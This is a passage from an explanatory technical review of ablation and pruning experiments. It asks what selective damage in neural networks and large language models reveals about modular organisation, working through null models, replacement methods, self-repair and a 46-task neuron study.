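| 10% | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| 30% | 49% | 91% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 9% | 51% | 30% |

If $x$ is the share of A left and $y$ the share of B left, then $x = (1-q)^2$ and $y = 1-q^2$. Eliminating $q$ gives the trajectory

$$y = 2\sqrt{x} - x.$$

The area under the curve is 5/6. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives a separability of 67%. The larger models in the 2023 test scored about 65–75% for code against general text. Random removal doesn't help distinguish the null model from a network with real modules. In the null model, it removes equal shares of A and B, so its curve follows the diagonal, as researchers would also expect in a network with real modules.

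The early part of a real trajectory also fits the null model rather well. When the largest OPT model had 65% of its accuracy on code left, it had 95% of its accuracy on general text, compared with 96% in the null model. The fit is worse later. When OPT had 20% of its accuracy on code left, it had 80% of its accuracy on general text, compared with 69% in the null model. The area score alone gives little reason to think that OPT has modules, though this comparison doesn't show that it has none.

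Some other results show much more selective damage than the null model predicts. Under that model, when A is down to 3% of its original level, only about 32% of B should be left. But pruning a vision transformer until its performance on mushrooms fell that far had almost no effect on the other image classes. The adding network kept 94% on one pair of numbers when the other was down to 20%. Csordás and colleagues also chose the parts to remove for each pair without looking for a contrast with the other, which makes their result much stronger evidence of separate parts than the pruning of code from language models.

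All these comparisons depend on the assumptions, and changing them can move the 67% a long way:

- **How unequal the contributions are.** In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean. Replacing it with a gamma distribution, which has an adjustable spread, gives 51% when the standard deviation is 0.71 times the mean and 81% when it is 1.41 times the mean. If all neurons contributed equally, selective pruning would do no better than random pruning.
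- **Whether the tasks share important neurons.** If neurons that matter for A also tend to matter for B, the separability falls, reaching zero when every neuron has the same ratio. If they tend to matter less for B, it rises, and in the extreme case the network really does have modules.
- **Whether contributions add up.** Accuracy is not a sum, and neurons depend on one another. If performance on both tasks were the square of what remained, the separability would be 76%.
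- **How well the scores measure contributions.** The model assumes perfect knowledge of $a$ and $b$, whereas real tests infer them from activity. Errors in the ranking would lower the separability, so a real test that reaches 67% may be finding more structure than the null model contains.

The selectivity in the null model is also real. An engineer could use it to weaken A with little damage to B. So separability can be useful without modules, although removing A completely would remove B as well.

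### What different controls rule out

A dissociation still makes modules more likely. Suppose 90% of modular networks and 60% of non-modular ones would show strong selectivity. Someone who started at even odds and then saw strong selectivity should put the probability of modules at 60%. If only 5% of non-modular networks would show it, that probability rises to about 95%. A good control strengthens the evidence by making non-modular networks less likely to show strong selectivity.

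One control is to match lesions by the damage they do instead of by their size. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, show that size can be a poor guide to damage. They identified weights that were important across several languages in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B and zeroed the top 1%. Perplexity on a standard test text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, an increase in loss of about 13.2 nats. Zeroing the top 1% of each subset of weights important for a single language left the model working reasonably well.

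Cui and colleagues measured how well the models' internal vectors could predict brain activity in people listening to a story. Across their models, the shared lesion reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60%. But a model with a perplexity in the millions would fail almost any test, so this drop is little evidence of what the missing weights do. The lesions for single languages are more informative, because they mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of the matching language. However, Cui and colleagues chose those weights for their importance to one language in particular, so selection by contrast could explain part of the effect.

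A researcher could enlarge a random lesion until it raises the overall loss as much as the targeted one, then compare the two lesions task by task. This guards against the resource artefact but not against selection by contrast. In the null model, removing 10% of the neurons selectively lowers A by 19 points and B by 1, while removing 10% at random lowers each by 10. The targeted lesion still looks selective, even though the total damage is the same.

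It is more useful to test the lesioned network on a third task, C, that played no part in choosing the neurons. New text of the same two kinds isn't enough, because in the null model the neurons really do contribute unequally to A and B. In that model, a targeted lesion harms C exactly as much as a random lesion of the same size. If A had its own module and C didn't use it, a lesion to that module wouldn't harm C at all.

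The lesion has to be large enough for the difference to show. When Pochinkov and colleagues pruned Mistral for medical papers, it kept 98% of its original score on law exams. They removed 3.4% of the feed-forward neurons on average across all kinds of text. For a lesion of that size, the null model predicts that about 97% of performance on an unrelated task would remain, so the law score is consistent with both explanations.

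### Comparing with random networks and random groups

Another approach is to scramble a network's structure and repeat the measurement. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of Filan and colleagues' work on clusterability, did this for 60 small image classifiers. The researchers removed 90% of each network's weights and compared the clustering of the remaining wiring with that of 320 shuffled copies.

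The results varied a lot between datasets. For pictures of clothing, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than every one of their shuffled copies. For handwritten digits, seven of the ten were. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one was, and five were less clustered than all their shuffled copies. With dropout, the counts were ten, ten and nine out of ten, respectively. This fits the suspicion of Pochinkov and Schoots that dropout makes networks more separable, although these results concern wiring in small image networks, not function in language models.

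The 2020 paper also trained networks on random images with random labels. When the networks could not learn the labels, their wiring was generally no more clustered than the shuffled copies. When they memorised the labels, all ten were more clustered than every copy. So the clustering seems to come from learning something, not just from running the training procedure. But the paper describes even the clustered networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

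Shuffling the weights also destroys the network's abilities, so a shuffled network can't serve as the baseline for a test that measures lost accuracy. Hod and colleagues instead compared clustered groups of neurons with random groups inside the trained network. Besides overall accuracy, they measured how far accuracy fell on each class of image and took the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes. Removing a group that served particular classes should produce a wide gap.

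In VGG-16, a large image classifier, disabling a clustered group mostly didn't cause more selective damage than disabling a random group. It reduced overall accuracy more, with average scores of 1.06 to 1.21 on a scale where 1 means no difference, but the gap between classes was narrower, at 0.79 to 0.88.

Unlike selective pruning, the method Hod and colleagues used grouped neurons by their wiring or by correlations in their activity, without looking at the classes. The resulting groups showed little selectivity for tasks. They did tend to respond to common visual features, and many classes share features, so the networks may still have parts that don't correspond to the classes.

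### Artificial aphasias

Researchers can also avoid selection by contrast if they choose lesions by their location in the model. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, using five models of about a billion weights each from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. (Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage.) Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one weight table of a single layer. They tested seven kinds of table, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block.

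Each damaged model then answered about 20 prompts that asked it to describe a scene, understand words and sentences, or repeat something. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms adapted from clinical tests for aphasia. Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 outputs this way, and used the same scoring on 6,000 samples of language from people, most of whom had aphasia.

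Feed-forward and attention lesions caused symptoms at about the same rate, in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively, but the mix of symptoms was somewhat different. Feed-forward lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, and attention lesions to problems with fluency and the forms of words. The difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions with a similar number of symptoms or a similar length of output, so it isn't just due to one kind of lesion being more severe.

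The difference is small, though. Measured as a single distance across all symptoms, the two symptom profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart, and 8.1 points apart when the lesion wiped out the whole table. Most of each profile is shared, so this looks more like a difference of emphasis than two modules. The symptom labels also depend partly on the scoring model, and Roll and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the impact of the lesions perfectly across all models and layers. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

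Earlier studies had reported that damaged language models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance, but much larger differences. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the damaged models' outputs, compared with 10.9% of the human samples. Trouble finding a word appeared in 22.2% of the human samples but almost none of the model outputs. In a smaller set of texts that speech and language experts labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model outputs did.

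Roll and colleagues advise reading a lesion profile as a stress test of the model, not as a description of what the damaged part normally does. Damage can put a network into states that never occurred in training, and the symptoms may come from the intact parts reacting to those states. For example, a model may repeat itself after losing part of its attention even if the missing part's function wasn't to prevent repetition.

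### Testing the test on networks with known modules

The most direct way to learn what a separability score means is to run the test on networks whose modules are already known. Béna and Goodman's two-module network is a small example. They built its structure themselves, so they could compare it with the specialisation they measured.

Something similar is possible in language models. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed gradient routing, which trains a model so that chosen data update only chosen weights. This lets developers decide in advance where a skill should go. A researcher could train several models this way, varying how much of the skill leaks outside its assigned weights. Someone who didn't know which weights were assigned could then run selective pruning on each model. If models with well-contained skills scored 95% and models with leaky ones scored 70%, a score of 70% on an ordinary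 model would suggest that its skill was leaky too. If both kinds scored 70%, the test couldn't tell them apart.

Calibration also needs networks known to have no modules, and these are harder to find. Nobody can be sure that an ordinary trained network has none, because training can produce separate parts that nobody designed, as it did in the adding network. The null model can stand in for a network without modules in theory, but its neurons don't interact, while those in a transformer do.

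## How does the result depend on what is removed and how?

Two researchers can ablate the same part of the same transformer and measure very different amounts of damage. The damage depends on what the later layers receive in place of the missing output, and on which other parts remain to compensate. It also depends on what the researchers count as a part, since a skill may not correspond to individual neurons.

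### What to put in place of the missing part

An ablation has to replace a part's output with some value, because later layers take that output as input. Zero is one possible choice, but the part may never produce an output of zero.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on half of all tokens and 7 on the rest, and the harm from a wrong value is the square of the error. Setting the activation to zero causes an average harm of (25 + 49)/2 = 37. Setting it to its mean, 6, causes a harm of only 1. Replacing it with its value on a randomly chosen token gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, for an average harm of 2. All three replacements remove the same information, because none depends on which kind of token the model is processing. Almost all the harm from zero comes from giving later layers a number far from the neuron's usual values.

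Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model process one text as if it were another. It can also contradict information from other parts of the model, which pushes later layers into states that never occurred in training. Training did not ensure that the model would behave sensibly in those states.

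Researchers use five main kinds of replacement:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the damage measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The effect of silencing the part | The part may never be near 0 |
| Mean | The part's average over a dataset | The effect of losing the variation around that average | If the part is usually at 0 or 10, an average of 5 is also strange |
| Resampled | The part's value on another text, chosen at random | The effect of swapping in information from the wrong text | Wrong information may do more harm than none |
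| Counterfactual | The part's value on an edited copy of the same text | The effect of losing the edited detail | The value still carries other information about the text |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The least possible damage from losing all information about the text | The constant suits only the dataset used to find it |

Counterfactual ablation replaces a part's value with the value it takes on an edited copy of the prompt. In an example from Li and Janson, GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and the edited copy has the same wording but different names. The replacement value still reflects a sentence about two people and a gift, but no longer reflects who they are. The method's main advantage is that this keeps the later layers in their usual states. But someone has to design the edit for each task,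 and if the skill in question is coding in general, it is hard to say what the edited copy of a page of Python should be.

Optimal ablation needs no such design. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on text $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the part fixed at the value $a$, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big),$$

the constant that keeps the ablated model closest to the intact one on dataset $D$. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage. A method that draws the replacement at random has an expected loss equal to an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

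Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical part was spoofing. Zero ablation also changed which parts looked important. Its ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These figures come from one small model and one narrow task, so they may not be typical.

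Selective pruning sets weights to zero, which makes it a form of zero ablation. This probably matters little for feed-forward neurons that are already at or near zero on most tokens. Attention neurons don't default to zero in this way, so zeroing them may cause spoofing on both code and general text. This could partly explain why attention pruning looked less selective than feed-forward pruning in three of the four models that Pochinkov and Schoots compared. Repeating the comparison with mean ablation would test this.

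Mean and optimal ablation raise a different problem for tests of separability, because researchers have to choose which dataset supplies the constant that replaces a neuron's activation. A neuron's average activation over code may signal that the text is code. Substituting that average would then harm performance less on code than on general text, making the neuron look less specific to code than it is. An average over general text would bias the result the other way. Researchers should at least use the same constant for both datasets.

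### Parts that compensate for each other

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top choice for the next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and run the rest of the model.

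The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers changed their output after an ablation, which offset some of the damage. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention in layer 20 to the same answer. Many later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top choice, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so this self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

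Other studies of attention layers, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), have also found self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found something similar in undamaged models. In five of seven families of open models, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. It averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers.

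Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer cancelled more of it. When they removed it, the similarity became positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer was supplying some of what was missing. This suggests that part of what looks like self-repair is a routine correction that shrinks or reverses when there is less to correct. They are cautious about this because removing the whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the compensation may have an unrelated cause. They also found no such cancelling in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the effects of ablation may differ between model families.

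Testing one part at a time is misleading when other parts can compensate for its removal. Suppose a model can do a task as long as it has either part X or Y. Removing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers accuracy by 100 points.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, give a better account. Imagine removing the parts one after another, and charge each part with the extra damage at the moment it goes. The Shapley value of a part is its average charge over all possible orders:

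$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[ D(\text{earlier parts and } i) - D(\text{earlier parts}) \Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of parts and $D$ is the damage from removing a set of them. If X goes first, it costs 0 and Y then costs 100. If Y goes first, the charges are the other way round. Each part therefore gets 50, and the shares add up to the full damage.

If the two parts back each other up unequally, their shares are unequal too. Suppose removing X alone lowers performance by 10 points, removing Y alone lowers it by 30, and removing both lowers it by 100. Removing X causes a drop of 10 if X goes first and 70 if it goes second, so its share is the average, 40. For Y, the drops are 30 and 90, so its share is 60.

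Shapley values divide the credit sensibly, but they hide how the parts work together. Three quite different networks give the same shares:

| How the parts work together | Damage without X | Damage without Y | Damage without both | Shapley values of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Each does half the work | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| Both are necessary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 and 50 |

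Judging whether a network is modular requires the middle columns as well as the last one. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty parts have more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers would have to estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

### A few neurons that every ability needs

Some ablations cause enormous damage without revealing any specialised part. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for very small sets of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They added random noise to a 30-token passage and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the neurons in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. (Qin and colleagues use "neuron" loosely. Most of these units were in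 the last step of a feed-forward block, and seem to be single entries in the vector that the block adds to the stream.)

Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B, and from 10.0 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$ in Gemma-7B. The paper's abstract reports a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for Qwen2.5-72B, but the detailed results show a rise that large only for Gemma-7B.

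Qin and colleagues also tested three models of about 70 billion weights on seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, exam questions, factual recall and following instructions. Every score fell to zero. Before the damage, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29% of the coding problems and 91% of the mathematics problems, which were in several languages. Someone who tested only coding could easily have called these three units "coding neurons".

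The size of Gemma's collapse also suggests a lot of spoofing. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma. A perplexity of $10^{21}$ is far worse, so the damaged model must be giving the correct tokens almost no probability. Losing information should make a model less certain rather than so confidently wrong. Qin and colleagues got nearly the same results at three levels of numerical precision in smaller models, so rounding errors are an unlikely explanation. Replacing the neurons with their means would be more informative. If the model then worked normally, it would need those neurons to have roughly their usual values, but not the information in them.

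The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are also a real example of parts that back each other up. Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four and measured the model's perplexity, which is 17.9 when the model is intact. Zeroing any one neuron raised it to between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

When the results are converted to loss, removing one neuron adds between 0.01 and 0.03 nats, and removing all four adds 11.39. The four single effects add up to 0.09 nats, less than 1% of the joint effect, so a researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would have dismissed all four. Shapley values divide the joint effect almost equally among the four neurons, at 2.82 to 2.87 nats each.

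### Directions in place of neurons

So far the removed parts have been neurons or groups of neurons. This assumes that a network keeps different functions in different neurons, which it has no particular need to do. Suppose two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b,$$

where one task needs $a$ and another needs $b$. Zeroing either neuron damages both tasks. But $n_1 + n_2 = 2a$ and $n_1 - n_2 = 2b$, so each quantity has its own direction in the space of activations. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with these directions, and a researcher can then delete $a$ without touching $b$.

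A rotation can't always separate two quantities. If $n_1 = a + b$ and $n_2 = b$, the directions for $a$ and $b$ are 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can make them perpendicular. The quantities can still be separated, because $n_1 - n_2 = a$, but this requires a map that stretches or skews the space.

Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a series of increasingly flexible tests. They multiply the vector of activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

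$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,].$$

Block $z_A$ is for one function, $z_B$ for another, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else. In the strictest test, $Q$ is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons. The next test allows any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. The loosest allows any invertible matrix, with a limit on how far it may distort the space. Ablating a block means applying $Q$, setting the block to zero, and applying $Q^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations.

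They score the outcome with a double dissociation index. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the accuracy that each task loses when they ablate its own block, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ the accuracy that it loses when they ablate the other task's block. Then

$$\text{index} = \max\big(0,\; \min(T_A, T_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)\big).$$

In one experiment, small recurrent networks (which process input step by step and carry a state forward) judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and got about 87% right on both tasks. Ablating the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour block cut it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller drop on a block's own task is 31.4 points and the larger drop on the other task is 3.6, so these averages give an index of 0.28. Guessing would get half the answers right, so even perfect separation could score only about 0.37.

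The main result comes from recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks that have little in common. One requires the network to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks with two activation functions, tanh and softplus:

| What the researchers ablate | Index, tanh networks | Index, softplus networks |
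|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Blocks found with an orthogonal map | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blocks found with an invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Ablating units is enough to show that the tasks are separable in the softplus networks, but in the tanh networks only ablating directions shows a clear separation. Even a search for the best assignment of units to tasks reached only 0.08.

A more flexible search may find separation more easily, whether or not the network is organised that way. With 256 units, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers and an invertible map has 65,536. Saha and colleagues also saved whichever version of the map did best during training on a stand-in for the index. This selection favours high scores, but they measured the final index on new trials.

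Several controls showed that the search's flexibility alone doesn't produce a double dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, maps fitted to the real tasks had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of distortion scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. Two pairs of tasks that share much of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the best settings.

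The controls are less useful for comparing one kind of map with another. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 may come from searching more possibilities. The search also misses good solutions. Every rotation is an invertible map, so a perfect search over invertible maps would never do worse than one over rotations, yet the softplus index fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with invertible maps. A low index could therefore mean that the search failed, even if the functions are separable. Ablating the same blocks and testing the network's other nine tasks would help to show whether a block serves one task or only does less for the other.

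The evidence for language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues report in their abstract that grammar and meaning separate under ablation, but their main experiments on language models test retrieval. They trained one block to find sentences with the same grammatical structure and another to find sentences with the same meaning. In GPT-2 XL, reordering the neurons gave no separation when they looked only at each sentence's nearest match. With an invertible map, the meaning block found grammatical matches at about 5% of the grammar block's rate, and the grammar block found matches in meaning at about 21% of the meaning block's rate.

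This shows that the two kinds of information are in separable directions, but not that the model uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions from which they could predict the strength of the motion or colour signal fairly accurately, but ablating those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A fair test in a language model would be to ablate the grammar block and check whether the model starts making grammatical mistakes while still getting the meaning right.

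### Learned masks over weights

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights. They argue that a unit can carry signals for several functions, like a wire, while the weights leading into it do the computing. Two functions may then share a unit but use different weights.

Trying every subset of weights is impossible, so the method trains a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each weight. The network's weights stay frozen. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of staying, and training adjusts these chances so that the masked network does well on one target task. A penalty on keeping weights lowers the chances of those the task doesn't need. After training, the mask keeps weights with a chance above 50% and removes the rest. The mask allows only ones and zeros because rescaling the weights could change what the network computes.

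The finished mask shows which weights are enough for the task. Swapping its ones and zeros removes only those weights, which tests whether the network can do without them. This test showed the double dissociation in the network that learned to add two pairs of numbers. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network, which got 2% right on the first pair and 100% on the other after Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for the first pair.

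They also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. When the feed-forward network kept only its addition weights and was given a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers. The recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

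Learned masks are also open to the objection about flexible search. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so it might assemble a working circuit that the intact network never uses. The swapped mask is a partial check, because removing weights the network doesn't use shouldn't hurt performance. The check works less well when functions overlap, since removing one function's weights also damages the other. It can also miss a backup, because the penalty favors keeping only one of two redundant copies, and the other could still do the task after the swap.

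### Skills that return after retraining

An ablation can make a skill disappear without deleting what the model needs for it. It may only have disrupted another step, such as turning a correct calculation into a written answer. If brief retraining restores the skill, disruption becomes a more likely explanation. Lo, Cohen and Barez reported in 2024 that language models can relearn concepts after researchers prune the neurons behind them.

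Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, give more recent figures for two versions each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much more active they were on the target skill than on ordinary questions and dialogue. They then removed up to 35% of the neurons, starting with those least specific to the target skill. For retraining, they used about 7,000 coding examples or 7,500 mathematics problems, and went through them twice. With 35% of the neurons gone, the scores were:

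| Model | Intact | After pruning | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 47% |
| Coding, 7B | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| Coding, 1.5B | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 43% |

Some of the damage was clearly disruption. Pruning harmed the larger mathematics model's ability to stop far more than its mathematics. With 30% of its neurons removed, the model got stuck repeating itself in 99.7% of its answers, but it still solved 68.7% of the problems because it often gave the right answer before the repetition began. Retraining cut the share of answers that got stuck to 22.8%.

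These results are weak evidence of where the skills were stored, because Siam and colleagues had removed the neurons that seemed least relevant. They also tried removing the most relevant neurons first. With about 10% removed, the target skill collapsed completely, while the other tasks held up fairly well. That is much more selective than the null model predicts, but the measures weren't equally strict. The target skill required an exact answer or a working program, while the other tasks were scored on how similar the damaged model's text was to the original's, which can stay high as the answers get worse. Siam and colleagues don't report retraining the model after this kind of pruning, which would have tested more directly whether the skill could return.

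Even if the skill had returned after retraining, the intact model might still have stored it in the removed neurons. The remaining neurons could have relearned it from the retraining data, or a weak backup could have grown stronger. A failure to recover wouldn't show where the skill was stored either, since the retraining may have been too short or used the wrong examples.

Researchers can estimate how much of a skill survived pruning by measuring how quickly it returns during retraining. If the pruned model recovers after 1,000 examples, while a similar model that never had the skill needs 100,000 to reach the same level, most of what the skill requires must have survived. Researchers can also retrain the model on only part of the skill. If a model that has lost its arithmetic is retrained only on addition and its multiplication comes back too, the examples can't have taught it multiplication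 from scratch.

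## What do recent ablation studies show about large language models?

Many pruning tests choose neurons by comparing two kinds of text, then measure the damage on the same two kinds. A more demanding test chooses neurons using one task, removes them, and checks which other tasks the model then does worse on. Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in models far larger than those in the early pruning work. They conclude that language models have modules much like those of the human brain, though other recent studies suggest a looser organisation.

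### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The tasks fall into four domains that neuroscientists link to separate networks in the brain. Eight test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and working out what a short Python program prints. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

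Every task consists of minimal pairs, two prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers. For example, "are" should follow "The keys on the table", and "is" should follow "The key on the table". A model gets a pair right only if it picks the correct answer for both prompts, so guessing would score 25%. Han and colleagues used a task with a given model only if the model got at least 60% of the pairs right.

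They then looked for the feed-forward neurons behind each task. The direct way would be to give one neuron its value from the other prompt, see how the answer changes, and repeat this for each of more than a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}.$$

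Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on each prompt, and $M$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its score is $(3-1) \times 0.2 = 0.4$. A neuron that responds to the plural but does not affect the verb scores zero.

Each task's list held the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

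An overlap of 12.9% means that two lists of equal length share about 23% of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons. An overlap of 3.0% means they share about 6%. The separation is still far from complete, because two random lists of this length would overlap by only about 0.05%.

The top neurons for the different domains mostly lie in the same middle and late layers, though language also has many in the early layers.

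### Testing neurons on other tasks

Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their values while the model did another. Suppose the neurons are the top ones for addition, and the model is choosing a verb for "The keys on the table". They replaced those neurons' values with the ones from "The key on the table" and left the rest of the model alone. If the neurons play no part in choosing the verb, the model's answer should not change.

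In tests of all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
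| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations and raises the average. If each domain is weighted equally, the losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points. For social reasoning, the overlap was statistically significant, but the difference in the ablation experiment was not.

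This is stronger evidence than separating code from general text, because Han and colleagues chose the neurons for addition without looking at any other task, so the selection didn't guarantee that they would matter for logic but not for grammar. Under the exponential null model, they would matter no more for logic than random neurons do, but the large losses within domains rule that out.

The results are also hard to explain by some tasks simply being more fragile than others. Physical tasks lost 16.0 points when the ablated neurons came from other physical tasks, but 4.2 when they came from other domains. Language tasks lost 20.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

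Han and colleagues also give one example in which the model writes its own answer. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. One prompt is only an illustration, but writing an answer is closer to a real use of the model than choosing between two answers.

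### Misleading values and small lesions

The method that causes the largest losses removes information and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In the verb example, the disturbed neurons carry evidence for "is" when the right answer is "are". Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

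| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods cause selective damage, so the misleading values inserted by counterfactual ablation don't explain the whole pattern, though they do explain most of its size. Averaged over the four domains, the loss within a domain is 18.3 points with counterfactual ablation but only about 4.5 with mean ablation and 5.0 with zero ablation. A model that loses 1.8 points on physical reasoning still has most of the ability. Self-repair may hide some of the neurons' importance, but the model mostly works without them.

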